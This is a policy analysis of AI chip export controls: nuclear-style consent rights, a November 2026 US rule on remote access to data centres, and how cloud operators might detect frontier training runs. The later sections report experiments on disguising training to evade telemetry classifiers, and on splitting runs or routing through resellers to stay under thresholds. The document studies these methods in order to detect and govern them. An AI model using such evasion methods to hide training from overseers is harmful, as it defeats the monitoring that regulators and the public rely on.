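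A trained model can also be copied quickly. The IAEA assumes that a country would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into part of a weapon, which gives inspectors time to raise the alarm. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 13 minutes. No inspection could give timely warning of that transfer, so a supplier of AI compute would have to apply the test of timely warning earlier, to the weeks or months of training.

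Consent rights are also hard to apply when a model is trained on chips from more than one country. Suppose Alibaba does 70% of a training run on American chips in Johor and 30% on Huawei chips in China. The proportionality principle used for plutonium would put 70% of the product under American conditions and leave the rest free, but nobody can divide a model that way. An agreement would need a cutoff above which the conditions cover the whole model, and companies would plan their runs to stay below it. It would also need a rule for a second model trained on the first one's answers. If the conditions carried over, they could eventually cover a large share of the world's models, and if they didn't, a company could escape them by training a second model.

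### Where the comparison fails

Uranium accounting works because the material lasts. If the books show 10 tonnes and the warehouse holds 9, something is wrong, and an inspector can weigh it again next year. Computing time is gone as soon as someone uses it. An inspector who counts 15,000 chips in Johor can calculate the most work they could have done in three months, but cannot tell what work they did. Logs could fill part of the gap if the operator kept them honestly and the tenant had not disguised the job.

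Chips also age quickly. Nvidia's B200 does more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, which came out two years earlier. A 30-year consent right over either chip would outlast its usefulness by decades, whereas permanent safeguards make sense for plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The supplier still has leverage over a customer that wants to stay near the frontier, because that customer has to buy new chips every few years and the supplier can look at its record before selling again. That leverage is weaker between sales, because a chip keeps working without further deliveries. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which gave the United States its leverage at Tarapur.

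No international inspectorate exists for AI either. DFAT describes Australia's conditions as additions to IAEA safeguards, which provide the basic assurance that nuclear material isn't going into weapons. In 2023 the IAEA applied safeguards in 189 states. A state that supplies chips would have to do the basic checks itself as well as enforce its own conditions, and its officers could enter a data center only with the host's permission. Judging by the Saudi agreement, the United States would probably inspect the halls that contained its own chips but have no right to see the hall next door.

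Other suppliers may matter most in the long run. Consent rights over fuel for Tarapur lost much of their force once France, and later China and Russia, could deliver it. Huawei already makes AI chips, and as they improve, a host that finds American terms too demanding could buy them instead. Belfield notes that American controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply key parts of the industry. Any of them could relax its rules or claim its own consent rights over the same chips. Two suppliers can share such rights, as Australia and the United States do over Australian uranium enriched in the United States, but that took years of bookkeeping between governments that trusted each other.

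Consent rights also raise a question of fairness, because the United States would decide whether Alibaba could train a model to rival OpenAI's, whereas Australia has no reactors competing with its customers'. American companies sell reactors, so nuclear trade has this problem too, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promises other countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons. Without a similar promise, a chip agreement would look to many buyers like protection for American companies. The United States could answer part of this objection by accepting the same reviews for large training runs at home.

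### Whether a supplier that consents is responsible

A right to approve training runs might also make the supplier state responsible for them. At present the United States can say that it sold some chips and that others chose what to do with them. If it approved a run in Johor and the resulting model caused a disaster, the injured states would point out that Washington had reviewed the plans and could have stopped the work.

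Existing law doesn't clearly support their claim. The rule on assisting wrongful acts covers only help to another state, and a veto is weaker than the control the ICJ required in *Nicaragua*. But Serbia's duty to prevent genocide depended on its influence, and a court that found a similar duty for AI would easily find that a signed approval showed influence. A supplier could limit this risk by consenting to broad classes of work in advance, as the United States did for Japan, but it would then know less about each run and have fewer chances to stop a dangerous one.

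## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

The United States has no consent rights over chips in Malaysia, but since November 19, 2026 it has had a rule that gives it some of the same control without Malaysia's agreement. Under the rule, a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center in any foreign country if the data center gives companies based in China or certain other countries a large amount of computing power. Separately, a license is required to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will ever use them.

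The full text is 132 pages long, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Part of it covers the checks that chip factories must make on the companies whose designs they produce, which matters less for rented computing.

### The license for chips that serve Chinese tenants

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and rent them to Alibaba. The seller has to work through these steps:

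1. Find out who will use the chips. The seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center of the kind the rule describes. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.
2. Identify the tenant's home. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. Alibaba counts because it is based in Hangzhou, and a subsidiary in Singapore would count too.
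3. Add up the computing power that the data center will give such companies. The license requirement starts above 12 million aggregate TPP. The 1,000 chips come to about 36 million.
4. Check whether the tenant will use the chips for a commercial recommender system, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. That work is exempt.
5. If it isn't exempt, apply to BIS, which decides case by case.

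The text that BIS published covers data centers "wherever located" and applies based on where the customer is headquartered, although Johnson describes the rule as restricting shipments to data centers in the embargoed countries.

It is unclear whether two Chinese tenants would trigger the requirement if they had 18 million TPP combined but neither had more than 12 million. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster uses the plural "companies". A cautious operator would add the two tenants' computing power together.

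The rule counts "linked data centers" as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition plainly fits a company's campus in Johor and its sister site in Indonesia if the company runs them together. It is harder to apply when a tenant rents from three unrelated operators and connects the machines itself, because the tenant may be the only one who knows that the sites work as a unit.

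Chips can also come to need a license long after they arrive. If the Malaysian company bought its chips to serve local banks and later rented them to Alibaba, the owner or operator would need a license for the change. The requirement applies even to a company that bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply, so a server assembled in Taiwan around the chips falls under the same rules as the chips.

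Operators that already had such tenants when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS warns that those who continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is odd wording for a legal prohibition, because it seems to threaten the operator's future chip purchases more than it outlaws the existing lease. An operator that already has all the chips it wants might take the risk, but few are in that position, since a data center that stops buying new chips soon loses its best customers.

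BIS exempts recommender systems because it thinks they "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is an obvious candidate for the exemption. But the same chips can recommend videos and later train a language model, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the tenant runs, which the operator may be unable to see. The license requirement mostly avoids this problem, because a seller needs to know only the tenant's identity and the number of chips.

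### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed but has more memory. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed it among chips with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with this figure.

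The threshold then works out as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each.
- 760 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at full speed.
- At 40% utilization, a realistic figure for a large training run, this falls to about 3 × 10^17.
- Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

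A run of 10^26 operations is about 43 times as large as what 760 H100s can complete in 90 days. Those chips would take more than ten years to finish it, and a company would need about 32,500 H100s to finish it in 90 days. For B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the threshold is about 333 chips.

So the rule takes effect far below frontier scale. If its only purpose were to stop frontier training, a threshold twenty times higher would still leave a tenant needing about six months for 10^26 operations. BIS has a broader purpose, however. It wants to control computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and a company can serve a good many users with 760 chips. Smaller training runs can also matter. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, which was close to the best American models when it came out in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the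 same computing speed for this purpose. The 760 chips could supply that many hours in about five months. (The figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, so developing such a model from scratch would take longer.)

The low threshold also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a run between countries. A tenant that placed 5,000 B200s each in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia would have 180 million TPP in each country, 15 times the threshold, and BIS would not have to prove that the sites were linked. The tenant would need to spread the 15,000 chips across at least 46 unlinked sites to stay below the threshold at each one.

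The known deals are well above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about 80 million. The engineers who brought hard drives to Malaysia rented 300 servers there, which would total about 38 million if they held H100s.

One weakness is that TPP measures speed, while 10^26 operations is an amount of work. A tenant that rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon is above the threshold, and one that rents 700 for three years is below it, although the second can do thousands of times more work. A regulator can probably accept this weakness, because an inspector can count chips, but checking the total number of operations would require records of everything the tenant ran.

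### Licenses for five countries

The second requirement, which applies whoever the tenants are, is a license for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The requirement about Chinese tenants still applies to these companies, so an American operator in Johor can buy chips more easily than a Malaysian operator there but can't freely rent them to Alibaba.

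The two requirements combine like this for new shipments:

| Shipment | License because of the tenant? | License because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian operator, for Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| 300 B200s to a Malaysian operator, for Alibaba, with no other Chinese tenants | No | Yes |
| 1,000 B200s to a Malaysian operator with only Malaysian tenants | No | Yes |
| 1,000 B200s to an American operator in Malaysia, for Alibaba | Yes | No, with monthly reports |
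| 15,000 B200s to a Japanese operator, for Tencent | Yes | No |

The third row will probably annoy host governments most. A Malaysian firm that rents only to Malaysian hospitals has to wait for the US government's permission, while Microsoft can build next door without it. One argument for treating them differently is that the US government can punish Microsoft at home if the chips go missing. But the different treatment also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

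The rule also restores older license requirements for several other groups of countries, including one that contains the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's chips for Abu Dhabi need a license because of their destination, even though the host, tenant and supplier are on good terms.

### Duties for sellers and operators, threats for hosts

The rule covers Alibaba because China is its home state, but it places no obligations on the Chinese government. Beijing doesn't have to license the training or answer questions about it. The case for home-state responsibility rested on China's authority over Alibaba's managers and engineers. The rule doesn't use that authority, and instead treats nationality as a warning sign for other people to look for.

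BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says that overseas data centers with customers from those countries must identify their end users. A seller in Taiwan may have to ask a Malaysian operator about its tenants, and the operator may have to ask a tenant in Singapore about its parent company.

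A lab with its headquarters in Singapore, an American parent and Chinese founders who choose the board seems to be outside the license requirement, because neither the lab nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But a careful seller would discover the founders' control and have to decide what it meant for the sale. Some sellers would refuse the sale to be safe. The headquarters test would also give Chinese companies with enough money a reason to move their headquarters out of China.

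The rule imposes no duties on host states, and an American regulation couldn't do so, but countries that "tolerate evasion" of it risk import restrictions and new license requirements. BIS may also downgrade a country's status in the US export control system, which could affect trade in other goods, and it may put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

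The rule's summary gives no test for toleration. The commerce secretary can act against Malaysia on far weaker evidence than Britain needed against Albania in the Corfu Channel case.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November rule

The US government had already tried a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration announced on January 13, 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In practice it sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy almost freely, embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most others, including Malaysia and Singapore, faced a default national limit of 790 million TPP through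 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) paired these controls with new license exceptions, which would have spared many ordinary buyers the wait for a license. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

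Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether that requirement still applied.

In its guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that the license requirement was still in force because it predated the Diffusion Rule, and that exporters should "continue to seek" licenses for such sales. Some exporters had presumably not been seeking them, and data centers were already running on the chips, so BIS let "bona fide operators" keep using and servicing the chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define the term.

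Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that the guidance also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, and says this may be a sign of more enforcement to come. But the guidance covered the delivery of chips, not their rental.

BIS had already set conditions on remote use in a January 2026 rule, which let companies apply to sell H200s to China under case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. Applicants had to list remote users connected with China and seven other places, and buyers had to screen their customers to keep out unauthorized ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The November rule applies a similar idea to data centers around the world. The combination is slightly strange, because a Chinese company may now need a license to use 1,000 H200s in Malaysia and can apply for one to install them in Shanghai,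 and both applications would get case-by-case review.

The November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control on model weights. If Alibaba trains a model on chips in Johor, the export rules no longer list that model's weights as a controlled item. The United States has in effect stopped trying to control the models and now concentrates on the chips. This is easier to enforce, but a mistake in granting a license can't be corrected once the training is finished.

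### Whether existing law covers rented computing

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to govern exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The law doesn't mention renting a computer over the internet, and BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left such rentals outside the agency's regulations. The new rule conflicts with those opinions more in some parts than in others.

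BIS's legal position is strong for new shipments. A chip sent from Taiwan to Malaysia is a physical item crossing a border, and BIS has long required licenses for goods based on the buyer's intended use, such as building missiles. Its old opinions didn't say that it had to ignore the rental business when deciding whether to allow a shipment. The Wiley alert similarly concludes that the rule materially narrows the earlier position but does not "entirely upend" it.

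Later changes of use are more open to dispute. BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in "end use or end user" within the same foreign country, so switching chips from a bank's work to Alibaba's might be a transfer even though nobody touches the server. An operator could reply that it is still running a cloud service, as before, and that it remains the user of its own machines. If every new customer were a new end user, every cloud contract would involve a transfer, which is hard to reconcile with what BIS told the industry for 17 years. The operator's argument seems a little stronger for a small tenant that shares the machines than for one that takes over the whole building.

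The rule's weakest part is its demand that existing services get a license. If a lease began before the rule, there may be no new shipment, user or use for the license to cover. This may explain why BIS threatened operators of existing services with future restrictions instead of calling them violators.

Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centers with Chinese tenants contestable. The dispute may depend partly on the wording of the 2023 requirement, which covers chips destined "to or for" a company based in China. A data center that an operator built to serve ByteDance alone is arguably "for" ByteDance. In May 2025 BIS had also warned that older catch-all controls could cover chips for a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.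 Neither argument applies to an ordinary commercial lease in a data center with many customers. If the old requirement already covered all tenants, BIS would hardly have needed a new one with a threshold and a grace period.

Members of Congress have generally assumed that export controls left a gap for remote access. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to bring remote access under the export control law. He argued to Congress that "physical export controls" don't apply to remote access and so give China a way to "sidestep" American restrictions, according to ABC News. The House passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, but it was still waiting in the Senate in mid-November. Senators were considering other measures, including bills to have the Commerce Department track AI chips and to let Congress review licenses for selling them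 to China.

An operator fighting the November rule would quote Lawler. The bill is evidence of how lawmakers read existing law, but it doesn't prove they were right, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bill would also cover more than the rule. No chips are exported when a Chinese company rents them in Virginia, and BIS describes its new control as one on overseas data centers. A law on remote access itself could cover rentals both in the United States and overseas.

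The courts may not settle any of this soon. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without first asking for public comment. The act also exempts export control decisions from most of the grounds on which companies ordinarily challenge federal regulations in court. An operator might have to break the rule and make its argument when BIS tried to penalize it, and a company that depends on Nvidia's next chip is unlikely to take that risk.

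### Support, criticism and the first deadlines

The rule's supporters in Congress welcomed it the day it came out. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in its press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that Chinese companies had been using such loopholes for years and that the rule would protect America's lead in AI. The better argument for the rule is consistency. If there are good reasons to keep Alibaba from having a chip in Hangzhou, most of them also apply when Alibaba uses the same chip remotely, because it gets the same model.

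That argument supports the requirement about tenants much more strongly than the one about countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five and didn't show that new licenses would work better than enforcing the old ones. The outlet is little known, but the objection is fair. Southeast Asia at least has documented cases of smuggling and large numbers of Chinese tenants. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from the published reasons. The Chinese government objects to the whole rule because it applies American law abroad, and would still object even if BIS published excellent evidence about all five countries.

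BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm under investigation for diversion. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

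This history makes it hard to predict how strictly BIS will apply the rule. "Case by case" can mean that Alibaba's operator gets a license in a month or never gets one, and the decision may depend as much on trade talks as on what Alibaba is training. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to see Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Nvidia's reported suspension of server shipments and the Chinese firms' rush to reserve capacity suggest that companies are acting before they know how BIS will apply the rule.

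BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as points for companies to raise. Operators with existing Chinese tenants need their licenses by February 17, four weeks later, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change either.

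## Whether an operator can tell that a tenant is training a frontier model

A host state can hardly act on a dangerous training run that nobody in the country could have noticed, whether the legal test is what the state knew or what it should have known. The operator is the party most likely to notice. The US rule of November 2026 also depends on what operators know, because chip sellers have to ask them who their tenants are.

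An operator can usually work out from its own business records who a tenant really is and how much computing power the tenant uses. It can probably tell whether the tenant is training a model or serving users if the tenant isn't hiding anything, although the best recent experiments used eight chips or fewer. It can't find out what the model can do without the tenant's help.

The form of rental affects how much an operator can learn without reading the tenant's code or data:

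| | Colocation | Bare metal | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the tenant is | Contract, ownership papers, payments, visitors to the building | Contract, ownership papers, payments | The same as bare metal, plus log-in records |
| How much computing power it uses | An estimate from power draw | Chips rented, multiplied by hours | The same as bare metal, plus how busy each chip was |
| Training or serving | Power draw and outside traffic | Also traffic between machines, if the operator runs the network | Also chip readings and storage patterns |
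| What the model can do | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Who the tenant is

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud providers already collect a lot of information about their customers, including legal names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses they log in from. A customer can fake much of this, and a small one using a stolen credit card may go undetected. Renting thousands of chips under a false name is harder because the deal involves lawyers and often a lender, who will ask how the tenant intends to pay for five years of service. If the tenant is a new subsidiary with no revenue, the operator will probably want a guarantee from the parent company, which would reveal who the parent is.

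Resellers make identification harder. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore cloud company, which rents them to a lab in Shanghai. The operator's records are accurate but list only the Singapore company. The operator can require the reseller to name its large customers, but must either trust the answer or check it.

For customers that deliberately conceal who they are, Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a company. Doing this for every customer would be unreasonable, but operators can afford it for the few that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Even with complete documents, an operator could still not know which country to record for a lab with ties to several.

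In January 2024, the US government proposed making customer checks compulsory for American cloud providers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the proposed rules, partly to carry out a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks. Providers and their foreign resellers would have needed written programs to collect, verify and keep information about foreign customers, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* adds that they would also have had monitoring and reporting duties. A provider would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS noted that other industries already had similar identification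 requirements.

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers appears never to have taken effect. It rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In March 2025, the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals still listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security does not seem to have issued a final version since. Even in force, the rule would have missed many leases in Southeast Asia, because it covered only American providers and their resellers, and not, for example, a Malaysian company renting out its own servers.

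BIS has since sought similar information through export licenses. According to the text on GovInfo, the customer screening in its January 2026 rule covers AI training as well as other cloud services, but it affects only companies that want to sell chips like the H200 to China. The November rule affects many more companies, and an operator that can't identify its tenants may have trouble buying chips.

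### How much computing power the tenant uses

Operators generally charge by the chip and the hour, so their billing records are a good starting point. Heim and colleagues call the method "compute accounting" and consider billing data very hard for a customer to falsify. For Tencent's 15,000 B200 chips over 90 days, the sum is:

- 15,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 32.4 million chip-hours.
- At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.
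- At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, they would perform about 1.05 × 10^26.

The full-speed figure is a ceiling. It doesn't show that Tencent trained a frontier model, since the company could have spent the same hours on a hundred small jobs. But a ceiling is useful for ruling customers out. A tenant with 500 of these chips could not have reached 10^26 operations in that time, so nobody needs to investigate it for a frontier-scale run unless it also rents elsewhere. (Some developers train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the ceiling.)

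A colocation operator bills its tenants for electricity rather than chip-hours. An eight-chip B200 server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 15,000 chips would need about 26 megawatts. An operator that knows which servers a tenant has installed can use the power bill to estimate roughly how many chips are busy. The estimate is rough because, as Heim and colleagues note, power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

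An operator should also record how fast a tenant's cluster can compute. If Tencent had used 15,000 chips for a month each at three different companies, each operator would have counted about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well below frontier scale. But each would also have seen a cluster fast enough to finish a frontier-scale run in three months. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking both total operations and speed.

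### Why large training runs stand out

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change to improve the result (the backward pass), and then change the weights (the optimizer update). In a large run, thousands of chips go through each step together and exchange results before starting the next. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, infer that training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as processing it with a finished model. A tenant can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it.

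Because the chips work in step, their power use rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity unused at its peaks. Serving users left about 21% unused, even though individual servers had high peaks.

Network traffic also differs. A training cluster exchanges large amounts of data internally at regular intervals and very little with the outside world. A chatbot service constantly receives questions and sends answers, usually with more traffic by day than by night. Training also produces large, regular writes to storage, because developers save copies of the unfinished model in case a machine fails. For a model with a trillion parameters, one copy can exceed 10 terabytes, since it includes the optimizer's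 records as well as the weights. A server that answers questions loads the model once and then writes much less.

Much of this information already exists. Six cloud providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collected such data about clusters and machines to improve their services. But a single reading isn't enough to identify training, so an operator has to watch how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 setups that were not training, and 101 of them had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic typical of training.

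### Experiments on telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Of these, 867 were training jobs, 352 used finished models, and the other 185 included scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. A program trained on half-minute samples of these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It also worked well on types of chip that were not in its training data.

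The researchers had disguised 421 of the 867 training jobs. When they tested the program on kinds of disguise missing from its training data, it detected about 92% of the training on average. The rate fell to 42.6% for the hardest kind, in which they had used their knowledge of an earlier version of the program to defeat it.

These readings come from software, so their reliability depends on who controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant can't tamper with the operating system, which is true of a managed cloud. Bare-metal and colocation tenants control the operating system and could report false readings. For these tenants, Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would have to sign the readings and protect them from tampering, and only approved monitoring software should be able to run.

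Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of relying on software. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The optimizer update was especially easy to recognize because it mostly moves data around in memory, which makes the chip's power drop briefly.

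They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested a program on each disguise after it had been given examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth, which an extra rule based on the drop in power raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. If the same losses applied at frontier scale, a 90-day run would take between four months and nearly ten, and the tenant would pay rent throughout.

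Somebody has to open the server to fit the probe, and a colocation tenant could refuse to allow that. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably also need to monitor the probe on site. Tencent's 15,000 chips would fill 1,875 eight-chip servers, though probes on a few dozen might be enough, since a large training run uses its machines in much the same way. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a very large run can go longer than five seconds between updates, so an inspector might need longer recordings.

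*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes a method for cases where neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted. The method measures how calculation times and memory delays change when a chip is under load. These changes can provide evidence that a chip is busy, but they are far from enough to identify a frontier training run.

These experiments fall well short of a test in a working data center. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine and did not test a service with many simultaneous users, the work an operator would most need to distinguish from training. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Heim and colleagues had already raised a similar concern about older experiments, some of which reached 95% accuracy, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves and real customers' jobs are less tidy. However, a larger run should be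 easier to recognize in some ways because it needs so much communication between machines. Rahman and Tajdari detected nearly all of their disguised training jobs that used several chips.

### Reinforcement learning and runs at several sites

Newer training methods don't always fit the pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program. Software grades the attempts, and the developer's code adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the computing can go into generating the attempts, which for a chip is essentially the same work as answering a user. A cluster might therefore look like a chatbot service most of the time and like a training run only occasionally.

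An operator could still notice that very little of the generated text leaves the data center. But a tenant testing its model or generating training data for a later one would look much the same. The tenant can also generate the text at one site and update the weights at another, in which case the operator of the first site would see no training. A rule based on 10^26 operations would have to specify whether the operations used to generate the text count toward the total.

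Mixing training with ordinary service also makes training harder to detect from a building's electricity use. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled a data center where training jobs ran on whatever chips were not busy with users. The total power draw became smoother, although sudden changes over short periods remained. An operator or grid company would therefore learn more from measurements of individual servers than from the building's meter alone.

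If a tenant splits a training run among Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, with 5,000 chips in each, every site still performs the usual training steps. The Malaysian operator could probably tell that its tenant was training something. It might also notice regular large transfers to the same foreign addresses, though some methods produce less traffic because they exchange updates only once every few hundred steps.

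The best way to find the other 10,000 chips is to compare customer records. If all three operators reported their large tenants to their governments and the governments shared the lists, the same parent company would appear on all three. That would justify asking the company whether the jobs were connected. Rahman and Tajdari say that any scheme for catching training runs split across operators depends on each operator recognizing training on its own machines.

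### False alarms at a large provider

A program that is right 98% of the time can still be bad at identifying which customers are training frontier models. Suppose a cloud provider has 500 large customers, of which five are training frontier models, 100 are training smaller ones, and 395 are doing other work, such as running chatbots. The provider checks each customer once, flagging 98.9% of those that are training models and 3.06% of those that aren't, as in Rahman and Tajdari's results.

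| Customers checked | Frontier training flagged | Smaller training flagged | Other work flagged | Share of flags that are frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 5 × 0.989 ≈ 4.9 | 100 × 0.989 ≈ 98.9 | 395 × 0.0306 ≈ 12.1 | 4% |
| The 20 with enough chips | 5 × 0.989 ≈ 4.9 | 3 × 0.989 ≈ 3.0 | 12 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.4 | 60% |

If the provider checks every customer, it flags about 116 to find the five training frontier models. Most of the others it flags are training models, but not frontier ones. Even if none of the other 495 customers were training anything, the program would wrongly flag about 15 of them, so three out of four flags would be false.

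The second row assumes that the provider first uses its billing records to pick out the 20 customers that have rented enough chips for a frontier-scale run. It then flags about eight of them, five correctly. But a provider with only 20 candidates could ask all of them what they are doing, and the program would be more useful for checking their answers. Heim and colleagues propose a similar procedure, in which the provider identifies the customer, asks it to declare the purpose of the work, compares the declaration with the readings, and investigates any mismatch.

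Checking continuously creates more false alarms. With a reading every 30 seconds, an innocent customer would be checked 2,880 times a day and set off about 88 alarms on average. The provider could require several hours of suspicious readings before acting, which would help if the errors were scattered but not if the program consistently mistook one kind of innocent work for training.

A false report to a regulator could damage a customer, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adjusting the program to its user, so that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company would. Under either setting, a single alarm would not justify cutting a tenant's power.

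Disguised training is a separate risk. If all five frontier developers were as hard to detect as the hardest case in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the program would find about two of them. The provider could still identify all five as large customers from its billing records, so it shouldn't clear a customer just because the program didn't flag it.

### What the model can do

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of what the model can do. DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models, but its training took only about 4 × 10^24 operations by the same arithmetic as above, or one twenty-fifth of 10^26. A company could also use 10^26 operations on a training run that produces nothing useful.

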